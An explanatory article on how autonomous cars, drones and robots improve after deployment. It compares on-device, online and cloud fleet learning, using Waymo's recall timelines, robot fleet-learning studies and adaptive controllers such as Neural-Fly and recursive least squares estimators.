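# When autonomous machines need to learn on board instead of in the cloud

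## What does it mean for a machine to learn after it is deployed?

Autonomous machines such as driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots use neural networks for most of their perception and a growing share of their steering. Neural networks are large mathematical functions that engineers fit to examples instead of writing out by hand. Engineers usually do this fitting in a data centre, using recorded drives, simulated flights or human demonstrations, and then copy the finished network onto the machines. A machine is deployed when it starts doing its real job among real people and conditions. On most machines, the network then runs as a frozen model, which stays the same until the developer approves a new release and sends it out, typically by radio as an over-the-air software update.

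A machine learns after deployment when experience from the field changes how it behaves later. This loose definition covers both a taxi company that retrains its cars' software at headquarters and a smart speaker that learns its owner's chosen wake word in the kitchen. Engineers use several overlapping terms for these arrangements, and distinguishing the terms requires some understanding of what happens inside a network when it learns.

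### Training, weights and the gradient step

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour. *Linear regression*, a lesson from Google's machine learning course, shows how training sets them in a model small enough to work by hand. The model predicts the miles per gallon of seven cars from their heaviness in thousands of pounds. Each prediction is a weight times the car's heaviness, plus a second adjustable number called the bias.

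Both numbers start at zero, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for every car. The loss measures how wrong that is: the average of the squared errors comes to 303.71. Next comes the gradient, the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Here it is −119.7, and the minus sign means that the loss falls as the weight rises. The update rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

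where the learning rate is a small multiplier that sets how far each step goes. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0 − 0.01 × (−119.7), or about 1.2. The same step moves the bias to 0.34, and the loss drops to 170.84. Four more rounds bring it down to 42.17.

Heavier cars go fewer miles on a gallon, so the model's weight should be negative, and the best fit to these seven cars is about −4.6. The first five steps instead push the weight up to 3.40, because that is the quickest way for the model to raise its predictions from zero. At this learning rate, the weight needs thousands more steps to come back down. A step can reduce the error on the current examples while moving a weight away from its best value, which matters for any machine that takes only a few steps in the field.

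Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training a network as a cycle of two passes. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the system compares them with the correct answers, called labels. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Inference is the forward pass alone, which produces a prediction without changing any weights. It needs far less memory than training because the computer doesn't have to keep intermediate results for a backward pass. It also needs no labels, so a car can run inference on its camera images even though they come without the correct answers.

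### On-device, continual, online and one-shot

On-device learning means changing a model's weights on the computer inside the machine itself. The term specifies only where the learning happens, not other details such as how long it continues. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the tiny chips inside sensors and wearables. One of its standard cases is a device whose owner records a personal wake word. The device learns the word on board once and needs no further adaptation. A car could similarly tune its network to its own cameras in the first week and then never update it again.

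Pavan and colleagues sort all such work by how the world changes after deployment. They write p_t(x, y) for the probability, at time t, of encountering an input x, such as an image or a sound clip, together with its correct label y. Training assumes that p_t does not change. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. It may happen once, at deployment, as with the wake word, or repeatedly. Vehicle developers limit shifts by defining an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work. If p_t never changes, Pavan and colleagues see no advantage in learning on the device, because the developer could collect more labelled examples and retrain offline, with more reliable results.

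When p_t keeps changing, some machines still need what they learned earlier and others don't. A pressure sensor that corrects its own drift can discard last month's calibration, but a headset that reads brain signals has to learn new commands while still recognising the ones its wearer already uses. From here on, continual learning means the kind the headset does, which never stops and must keep old skills while adding new ones. Some writers call it lifelong learning, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, treats the two names as near synonyms.

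Continual learning can be slow. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of large pretrained models for robots, places it in "slower outer loops", separate from real-time adjustment, which the review calls online adaptation. The review gives online adaptation a low computing budget and continual learning a moderate one. One of its examples builds photorealistic copies of real places from a robot's logs and retrains the robot in them.

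Online learning means updating a model from each new experience as it arrives, wherever the computation runs. Definitions vary. Google's glossary counts any frequent or continuous retraining as online, while *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, uses the term only when every update uses exactly one data point. Many readers also take "online" to mean "connected to the internet". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* avoids the word for that reason, and distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

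Online learning can happen entirely on servers. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developer releases new versions throughout the day and takes about one and a half to two hours after each release to collect the data for the next update. No learning happens on the programmers' laptops. (On the strict one-data-point definition, this is very fast batch learning, not online learning.) A car maker could do fleet learning the same way, pooling data from many cars to train one model and sending frequent updates to all of them soon after the data arrives. Each car's computer would only run inference.

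One-shot learning means learning a new category or task from a single example. The term doesn't specify where or how often the learning happens. Google's glossary distinguishes it from one-shot prompting, in which a user includes one worked example in a language model's input. Prompting changes the model's answer without changing its weights.

A system can have any of these properties without the others, so researchers who want several must specify each one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), on agents that learn by trial and reward, does this for three related conditions, none of which implies the other two. The agent must keep updating during deployment, run continuously without resets, and manage without outside signals that a new task has begun.

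### Where the learning runs, and how its result takes effect

Real systems can be compared mainly by where the learning computation runs and how its result takes effect. The computation can run on board the machine, nearby (for example, on a server in the same warehouse or depot), or in the cloud, meaning a distant data centre. The new weights may start controlling the machine at once, or only after a person or an automatic procedure has checked them. The checks can range from a short test on familiar examples to a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

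A machine can learn on board with careful checks or in the cloud without them, as four ordinary cases show. People tend to assume that where a machine learns determines how carefully its learning is checked.

| Case | Where the learning runs | How the result takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi software | Cloud | After simulation and a safety review |
| Ride matching | Cloud | At once |
| Personal wake word | On board | At once, then frozen |
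| Phone keyboard, shared model | On board, then pooled in the cloud | On release, with room for tests first |

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is the clearest example of cloud learning with checks before release. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes using large models, too big for a vehicle, to train smaller ones that run on board. When Waymo finds poor driving in its records, it generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in simulation. Waymo releases the improved software only after it passes the company's safety framework.

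Lyft, the ride-hailing company, also runs its learning on servers, but it uses the results right away. Behdin and colleagues report that its system for assigning drivers to riders continually updates its estimates from real matches. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft tested the learning procedure by switching between the old and new methods in live service and comparing outcomes, but no one approves each new set of estimates. That is tolerable when a poor update means a longer wait for a ride, but much harder to accept when the system is steering a car.

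MLSysBook's *On-Device Learning* explains how Google's Gboard keyboard splits learning between phones and a server through federated learning. Each phone learns from its owner's typing and sends only its changes to the model. The server combines these changes to improve a shared model, while the typed text stays on the phone. The developer can test the combined model before sending it back to the phones. If a phone also adapts its own copy to its owner, that adaptation skips the test, and phones then drift into different versions that no one can measure centrally.

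Some research uses "where" in a different sense. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sorts methods by how, when and where a system changes, but its "where" means the part of the system that holds the change, either the weights or the software around them, rather than the computer that does the work. The example below depends on this distinction between weights and software.

### A sign the car has never seen

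Suppose a town puts up a sign with a new symbol that closes a street to through traffic while children walk to school. A driverless car trained before the symbol existed reaches the sign on a school morning.

The car may learn nothing from the unfamiliar sign. Its frozen network processes the image like any other and returns the known category that fits best, or a low score for all of them. A frozen network can sometimes respond sensibly to things its training never covered. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where a model with broad knowledge of images and text can prompt the car to turn around. But seeing the sign on Monday doesn't change the network, so the car will process it the same way on Tuesday.

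The car may instead remember the sign by storing a picture, a location and, if anyone supplies it, the meaning. This is fixed-weight adaptation, which changes behaviour through memory, calibration or a few bounded coefficients while leaving the weights unchanged. Detailed maps already work roughly this way; Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens them to a "mental memory" that the driving software uses as one more input. On Tuesday the car looks up the entry and takes another street. The entry helps at a different corner only if the software also compares new camera images with stored ones. If the entry is wrong, deleting it returns the car to exactly its earlier state.

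Changing its own weights is a bigger step for the car. It first needs a label, perhaps from a passenger or a remote operator, because without a right answer it has no loss and so no gradient. The on-board computer then takes some gradient steps on that single picture, which makes the learning both on-device and one-shot. But the same weights also recognise stop signs and speed limits, so each step that improves the score on the new symbol shifts the scores on the old ones by an unmeasured amount. The car can keep driving with the old weights while it tests the new ones on a stored set of familiar signs, or until engineers at the depot have looked at them. Such tests have limits, because according to Pavan and colleagues, a basic constraint of on-device learning is that nobody can validate the final model before it starts work, since that model does not exist until the device has learned.

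The car may instead report the sign so that the developer can cover it in the next release. It uploads the images, and the developer labels them, finds similar cases from other cars, retrains the model, runs simulations and sends out an update. Every car in the fleet can then recognise the symbol, including cars that have never been to the town. Until the update arrives, the car that found the sign can't recognise it either. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI for machines that act in the physical world, favours a controlled loop of this general kind because it lets developers verify that the model has gained a new skill without losing old ones.

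A developer can combine these approaches. For example, the car can remember the sign on Monday and report it that evening, which gives it a stopgap without changing any of its model's weights.

Some argue that a fixed system must get worse as the world changes, and Behdin and colleagues conclude that a deployed agent should never stop learning as long as it gets a trustworthy signal of how well it is doing. Others argue that buyers and the public need a system that is competent and tested before it arrives, and need every later change to be tested too.

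## How do vehicles and robots improve without learning on board?

A driverless car can improve even if its network never learns on the road. Its developer keeps training a copy of the network in a data centre and from time to time installs the new version in the car. Developers ordinarily improve fleets through this cloud loop, so the case for learning on board depends on what the loop does badly or slowly.

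### From one odd event to a new release

Suppose a car meets the new sign that closes a street on school mornings. The company has to find those few seconds in a whole day's driving. One method is a trigger, a small test that runs on the car and saves a clip when it fires. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described one trigger that fired when the cameras and the radar disagreed, and another that fired when a detected object flickered in and out of view. Waymo also searches after the drive, using a model called the Critic to go through the logs of millions of miles a week and flag poor driving. Waymo adds reports from riders and local residents.

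The clip then needs labels. Waymo uses automatic labellers, which can be larger and slower than the network in the car and can use frames recorded after the event. The developer adds the labelled clip, and similar ones from other cars, to the existing training data, so each round of retraining still includes thousands of ordinary stop signs. Waymo also trains its driving model in simulation, where the Critic supplies rewards and penalties.

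Replaying a recorded clip is not enough to test new software, because the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the software does. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which traffic reacts. Waymo (2026) shows one that follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and then switches to camera and lidar images produced by a generative model (lidar measures distance with lasers). Developers also rerun old cases to check whether the retrained software handles any of them worse. Before releasing a safety-relevant update, Waymo applies the twelve acceptance criteria in its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), in addition to any approval the law requires.

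Developers release a new version in stages, sending it to some of the cars and watching them before sending it to the rest. For example, one version that Waymo made in August 2025 did not reach most of its cars until mid-September.

### Why the car sends clips

The car has to be selective because its radio link is far too small for its sensors. Schafhalter, Krentsel and colleagues, in *TURBO*, a system that runs part of a car's perception in the cloud, put the sensor output of an autonomous vehicle at over 8 gigabits per second. They give 100 megabits per second as the target for a 5G uplink. In an hour the car therefore records

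8 gigabits/s × 3,600 s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3.6 terabytes

while the link, at full target speed, carries 45 gigabytes. Sending one hour of driving would take 80 hours.

Compression reduces the data a car must upload, but not enough for the link to carry all of it. In *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026), ordinary video compression shrank 286 gigabytes of Waymo camera images to 4.2 gigabytes, a factor of 68. Even if lidar and radar data compressed as well, which is a generous assumption, the car would still need about 118 megabits per second to upload everything continuously. The link can carry a 20-second clip in under half a minute, because the same compression shrinks it from about 20 gigabytes to 300 megabytes.

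Cars could unload their recordings over a cable at the depot instead of by radio. At 10 gigabits per second, an hour's recording would take 48 minutes to unload. But someone would still have to store and search the data, and a fleet of 3,000 cars produces about 11 petabytes in an hour of driving, nearly all of it uneventful.

### Weeks from event to fix

The clearest public record of the whole loop is Waymo's account of a fault involving school buses. US law requires car makers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo's dated account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

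Waymo's cars are designed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The software version of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. It validated the fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

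Waymo took 56 days to get from the first known event to the last installation. It reached a decision after 38 days, began installing six days later, and completed the staged rollout in another 12. Waymo knew of no collisions, but police issued 12 related citations, the latest on 14 November, during the rollout.

Another incident occurred on 1 December, after the fix, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The car behaved properly until the worker wrongly answered "No", and it then drove past the extended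 stop arms.

People were also the bottleneck in the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm, under a protocol from the company's early days. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests piled up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Three days later it announced a fleet-wide update that would tell the cars about regional outages. Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January that the update was still rolling out. The update could not help during the outage itself, which is the weakness of any improvement process that takes weeks.

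In 2026, Waymo issued a software update to address its cars driving into freeway construction zones. On 11 April, one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and that Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. The update began on 16 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026).

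NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the other case, in which an empty car encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April. By the end of that day, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the maps in every affected car. It was still developing a lasting remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. The same-day changes worked by keeping cars away from the problem, without retraining.

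| Incident | First known event | What Waymo did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Hotfix on all cars by 17 November | 56 days |
| Power cut | 20 December 2025 | Update still rolling out on 5 January | More than 16 days |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Software update began 16 June | 66 days to the start |
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Weather limits and maps changed | Same day |

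The June update didn't solve the freeway problem either. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three more of its cars entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then filed two further recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still in development. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

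Learning on board probably would not have fixed the school bus problem much faster. Uploading a clip takes seconds or minutes, while Waymo spent its time noticing a pattern across many cars, finding the cause and checking the fix. A single car that passed a school bus had no signal that this was wrong, because its software had calculated that the maneuver was considerate. It could not have learned from the event until a person or a monitoring system marked it as a mistake.

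The bus case also shows that sharing one model spreads faults as well as fixes. Waymo's hotfix reached even cars that had never encountered a stopped school bus, but the fault had reached them the same way, in a fleet-wide release.

### Sixteen robots and one learner

Waymo checks every release, and its loop takes weeks. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that took minutes but left out the checks. The system, LWD, was developed mainly at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, and it trained a single network for 16 two-armed robots at once.

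The network, also called a policy, is a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "Make Tea" and produces about one second of movement commands at a time. Before any robot started work, the researchers trained the network on 652.5 hours of stored data, about half of it from human demonstrations. The rest came from earlier robot runs and from sessions in which a person deliberately explored ways of failing. Roughly a third of all the data was failure data.

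LWD uses reinforcement learning, which means learning from trial and reward. The reward is sparse: 1 if an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise, with nothing along the way. Making a cocktail takes three to five minutes, or up to 9,000 control steps, so a second network, the critic, has to estimate how promising each action was. It learns by moving its estimate towards a target:

target = reward during this action + γᴴ × (a high quantile of the values at the next state)

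H is the 30 steps of one action and γ is a discount of 0.9999 per step, so success five minutes away still counts for about 40% as much as immediate success. Unusually, the system learns the whole spread of values that past actions led to from a given situation, then uses one of the better ones, set by the quantile. If the robots usually spill the tea but sometimes pour it well, an average would hide the good pours. When the spread is wide and the estimate uncertain, LWD picks a lower quantile, which makes it more cautious.

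A further training rule then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic scores highly, while a frozen copy of the original policy keeps it from drifting too far. Live training changes only the part of the policy that generates movements, not the part that processes images and language.

In the live stage, four robots restocked groceries and three worked on each of the four longer tasks. A person could take over when a robot was going wrong, and the system recorded the correction. Each robot uploaded complete episodes, and a central learner trained on an even mix of stored and new data. Every 50 training steps, the learner broadcast a new policy, which the robots loaded between episodes. In an eight-hour run, episodes became available for training a median of 41 seconds after they ended, and new policies reached the robots a median of 38 seconds after they were published. Each experiment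 lasted four hours, which gave about 60 robot-hours of experience.

Wang and colleagues compared the result with three alternatives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only imitates the demonstrations, while HG-DAgger also imitates successful live runs and human corrections. RECAP learns from rewards, but in separate rounds of collecting data and training. They also scored LWD before its live stage.

| Task | SFT | RECAP | HG-DAgger | LWD before live stage | LWD after |
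|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf restocking | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correcting misplaced items | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Freezer restocking | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Open-cooler restocking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Gongfu tea | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Fruit juice | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cocktail | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
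| Packing shoes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The grocery tasks were nearly solved already, so the live stage helped mostly on the long tasks, where it raised the average from 0.79 to 0.91. The robots also finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster than under SFT. Wang and colleagues call the 0.95 a success rate, but on the four long tasks human evaluators scored each sub-step as 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the scores. A score of 0.9 for making tea therefore doesn't mean that the robot made a complete pot nine times out of ten.

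*Learning while Deploying* (2026), AGIBOT Finch's own summary, credits the gains on long tasks to experience that imitation struggles to use, such as failed attempts, partial progress and recoveries. The results in the table fit that explanation, since HG-DAgger did worse than plain SFT on the tea task.

LWD learns online but not on device: new experience changes the model within minutes of arriving, while the robots only run the latest policy and never compute gradients. No one tests a new policy before the robots receive it, so an update from the cloud can be as unchecked as one computed on board. That may be acceptable when the robots are handling tea and staff are standing by. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that the method doesn't explicitly model safety.

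### What more robots add

LWD used one fleet size, so it can't show how much of the gain came from pooling. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) varied the fleet size, using up to 96 of AgiBot's newer G2 robots. The robots started with a policy that people had trained by demonstration and correction, then learned only from their own attempts. Operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

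When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of footage from just before the end of the attempt and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did in those moments. The researchers tested every policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials on each.

Only one task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, used all 96 robots. The starting policy succeeded at it 79.2% of the time. Training with 16 robots raised this to 86.7%, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%. Training with only eight robots made the policy worse than the starting one, both on this task and on a stool-assembly task, possibly because a small fleet has too few successes to match the variety of its failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected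 more data. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more attempts, though a fleet operator who adds robots gets both.

More frequent updates didn't always help. On phone packing with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% when a new policy was sent out every 500 training steps, 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps, and 75.0% with updates every 100 steps. Without the search for similar moments, the success rate fell to 64.2%, well below that of the starting policy.

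The 96 robots produced about 5 gigabits of data per second, since one phone-packing episode fills 1.58 gigabytes and they finished about 24 episodes a minute. They had a dedicated 30-gigabit link, and their policy also ran in the cloud. Most messages carrying movement commands back took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any wait for the computation. That delay is fine for robots working at a table, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in a quarter of a second.

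### A large model in the cloud teaches a small one on board

AdaptAV, the system with the 68-fold compression, retrains the network of a single vehicle, so a fleet isn't essential. It is designed for cars that carry a small network because they need answers quickly. On the kind of computer that vehicles carry, a small object detector called SSD-MobileNet takes about 5 milliseconds per image, while a much larger one, Faster R-CNN, takes 130. But the larger one is far more accurate. On Waymo's public dataset, it scored 52% on average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, while the small one scored 23%.

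AdaptAV therefore runs the large detector in the cloud. The vehicle streams compressed video, and the large detector labels the objects in it without human help. The system retrains the small detector on those labels and sends it back to the vehicle. To avoid training on thousands of near-identical frames, the cloud keeps only some. Keeping the frames where an object appears or disappears worked best overall, better than taking every *n*th frame.

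Zhu and colleagues trained both detectors on Waymo's images, then used about 40,000 frames from a different driving dataset to simulate a vehicle in unfamiliar surroundings. The small detector's average precision on cars rose from 0.6% to nearly 60% after four rounds of retraining on about 9,000 images each. Ten passes over one round's data took 178 seconds in the cloud. The small detector's file is only 28 megabytes, so sending it back to the vehicle is quick. The vehicle can run the old and new versions side by side to switch over smoothly, which adds less than a millisecond per image.

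The jump looks large partly because it starts from only 0.6%. The same detector had scored 49% on cars in Waymo's images, so much of the gain was recovery from a change of dataset. The small detector also learns the teacher's mistakes, and on Waymo's data the teacher scored only 45% on people. Zhu and colleagues tried the system on a small autonomous shuttle, with about 14,000 frames, but for that trial they report only that the loss fell over four rounds, not whether the shuttle detected more objects. The loop also has no safety test before a new detector takes over.

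### Sending weights instead of footage

China, the European Union and South Korea all restrict sending personal data abroad, which sometimes prevents companies from exporting street video because it contains faces and number plates. Federated learning, which Google uses for its keyboard, avoids this problem because each participant trains on its own data and shares only model weights. In driving, the participants so far are usually whole sites rather than individual vehicles.

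NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system with two training sites and a coordinating server in Japan. The sites take turns training a shared model. Each trains it on its own recordings and returns the updated weights to the server, which passes them to the other site to continue training. This avoids having to merge conflicting changes. Sending the weights uses little data compared with sending video, since one of NVIDIA's models is about 200 megabytes.

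NVIDIA has released a dozen models this way, for jobs such as reading signs and predicting other vehicles' paths. It reports that most did as well as or better than models trained at a single site, but gives no figures. In its one example, the US-trained model recognised a road sign only as a whole, while the shared model also read the two numbers on it, 80 and 12. With a single worldwide model, the company also avoids a separate approval process in each country.

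In this arrangement, the cars record footage and the servers at each site train on it. With federated learning, each car could instead train on its own footage and send back only the change in its model's weights, which would avoid the 80-hour upload. But each car would then have to do the work that the cloud does in these systems, including finding the right answers to learn from.

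## How far can a machine adapt while its network stays fixed?

Most changes a machine meets in the field are simpler than a new road sign. Tyres wear, a camera shifts in its mount, the wind picks up, or someone loads a heavier parcel. In these cases nobody has to supply the right answer, because the machine can predict how it will move and then measure how it did move. Often it can correct for the difference without changing its network's weights.

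### Estimating one number while driving

Suppose a mechanic refits a car's steering sensor slightly crooked, so that it reads zero when the wheels point half a degree to the left. The car drifts left although its software expects it to go straight. A gyroscope measures the drift, and the software can work backwards to the error. At small angles,

turn rate = (speed ÷ wheelbase) × wheel angle

so when the sensor reads zero, the measured turn rate y should equal φ × offset, where φ is speed ÷ wheelbase. With a perfect gyroscope, one reading would be enough. Real gyroscopes are noisy, so the software has to combine many readings and give more weight to those taken at speed, where the same offset causes a bigger drift.

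A standard way to do this is recursive least squares. It stores only two numbers, the current estimate of the offset and its uncertainty P, and updates both after each reading:

K = P × φ ÷ (R + φ² × P)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (y − φ × old estimate)

new P = P − K × φ × P

R is the noise in the readings. The part in brackets is the residual, the difference between the measured turn rate and the one that the old estimate predicted. K, the gain, sets how far the residual moves the estimate. Here are three readings for a car with a 3-metre wheelbase, starting from an estimate of 0° with P and R both set to 1:

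| Speed | φ | Measured turn rate | Predicted turn rate | Gain K | New estimate | New P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 2 | 1.4°/s | 0°/s | 0.40 | 0.56° | 0.20 |
| 12 m/s | 4 | 1.8°/s | 2.24°/s | 0.19 | 0.48° | 0.048 |
| 12 m/s | 4 | 2.1°/s | 1.90°/s | 0.11 | 0.50° | 0.027 |

Fitting all three readings at once would give 0.51°. The small difference arises because the starting guess of zero still biases the estimate slightly toward zero.

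The gain falls as readings accumulate, which steadies the estimate but eventually almost stops it from changing. After 1,000 readings at 12 metres per second, the gain would be about 0.00025. If the car then hit a kerb and the offset jumped by a degree, the next reading would move the estimate by only a thousandth of a degree. Engineers prevent this by adding a small constant to P before every reading, so that the uncertainty never falls to zero. Autoware's *Steer Offset Estimator*, part of an open-source driving system, does this and also skips readings taken at low speed or in sharp turns, where the simple formula for the turn rate no longer holds.

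comma.ai's openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, estimates several such numbers at once. Its module *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd* uses a Kalman filter, a relative of recursive least squares that also models how the car moves between readings. The filter estimates the steering offset, the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel must turn to turn the road wheels) and a factor for tyre stiffness. Hard limits keep a bad reading from doing much damage: the offset may change by at most 20 degrees per second, and the estimated sideways tilt of the road must stay within 10 degrees.

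comma.ai splits the offset into a slow part, for causes such as wheel alignment, and a fast part, for causes such as banked roads. On one heavily banked turn the fast part reached almost four degrees. An earlier estimator based on gradient descent kept the car too far to the inside or the outside of its turns, and the Kalman filter removed that bias.

None of this changes openpilot's neural network, which still proposes a path while the estimated values help turn that path into steering. But the estimates can only describe changes that the car model has parameters for. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* applies one stiffness factor to both the front and rear tyres, so no value of that factor can describe a car whose rear tyres alone have lost grip.

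### A few coefficients on top of frozen features

For a steering offset, engineers can write down the formula and leave one number open. They can't easily do that for the force of a strong wind on a drone that is tilting and accelerating. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, had a neural network learn the formula instead. They describe the unexplained force on the drone as

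force ≈ φ(motion of the drone) × a

Here φ is the output of a network that takes in the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands, and a is a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. In flight the network stays fixed and the drone updates only the coefficients.

The team, at the California Institute of Technology, trained the network on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six wind conditions from still air to 6.1 metres per second. Because a drone leans into the wind, the network could learn to associate each wind's effect with the drone's typical lean in that wind, and then make errors when the drone leaned the same way in a different wind. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to identify the wind condition from the first network's features, and penalised the first network when the second succeeded. Information about the wind then had to go into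 the coefficients.

In flight, the coefficients change according to this law:

rate of change of a = −λa − PφᵀR⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀs

The middle term is the continuous-time form of the recursive least squares correction, with y now the measured force. The −λa term makes the coefficients decay towards zero when the measurements carry little information. The last term uses s, which combines the drone's position and velocity errors, so straying from the path also changes the coefficients.

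The last term is there for stability. Simply attaching an estimator to a controller can make them amplify each other's errors. An adaptive controller played a part in the fatal crash of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967. O'Connell and colleagues prove that, under their law, the drone's distance from its path shrinks exponentially until it is within a certain bound. That bound is larger when the sensors are noisier, the wind changes faster, or the frozen features miss more of the force.

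A 2.6-kilogram drone flew a figure of eight in a wind tunnel, and its average distance from the path was measured in centimetres. The conventional controller in the table corrects accumulated error slowly. L1 and INDI are adaptive methods that estimate the disturbing force directly, without learned features.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 6.1–10.9 m/s, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
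| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate throughout, even in winds twice as strong as any in its training. Its error was 37% lower than INDI's at 4.2 metres per second, but only 14% lower at 12.1. Neural-Fly did almost as well with features trained on a different, smaller drone. The whole computation took about 10 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card.

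Later work has improved both the features and the updating. *Learn Structure, Adapt on the Fly* (Ujjawal, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a drone that carries a robot arm, whose balance changes whenever the arm moves or picks something up. The controller applies recursive least squares to the frozen features of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Old readings gradually lose weight, so roughly the last hundred count. If the prediction error stays large, the system resets P to its starting value, which makes the gain large again and solves the kerb problem.

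Training used payloads of 0, 200 and 400 grams, and the test flights carried 500 grams. On a fast pick-and-place flight, the tracking error was half that of Neural-Fly. Most of the improvement came from the frozen part, since the error was still 40% lower than Neural-Fly's with the online updates switched off.

*Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the force that the features miss. Neural-Fly's features depend on the drone's present motion, which suits a steady wind better than a sudden shove or a swinging load. Yang and colleagues compute their features from a short window of past motion and train them in simulation on random disturbances. They then add a feedback correction that compares the estimated force with the force inferred from the drone's motion and removes part of the difference. With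 the best coefficients, the remaining error depends on how quickly the unexplained force changes instead of its size.

### Recognising conditions from recent motion

In Neural-Fly, a separate law updates the coefficients. A network can also adapt internally, by working out the current conditions from the machine's recent motion. The best-known example is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (*RMA*, 2021) developed for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. They trained the system in two stages, both in simulation.

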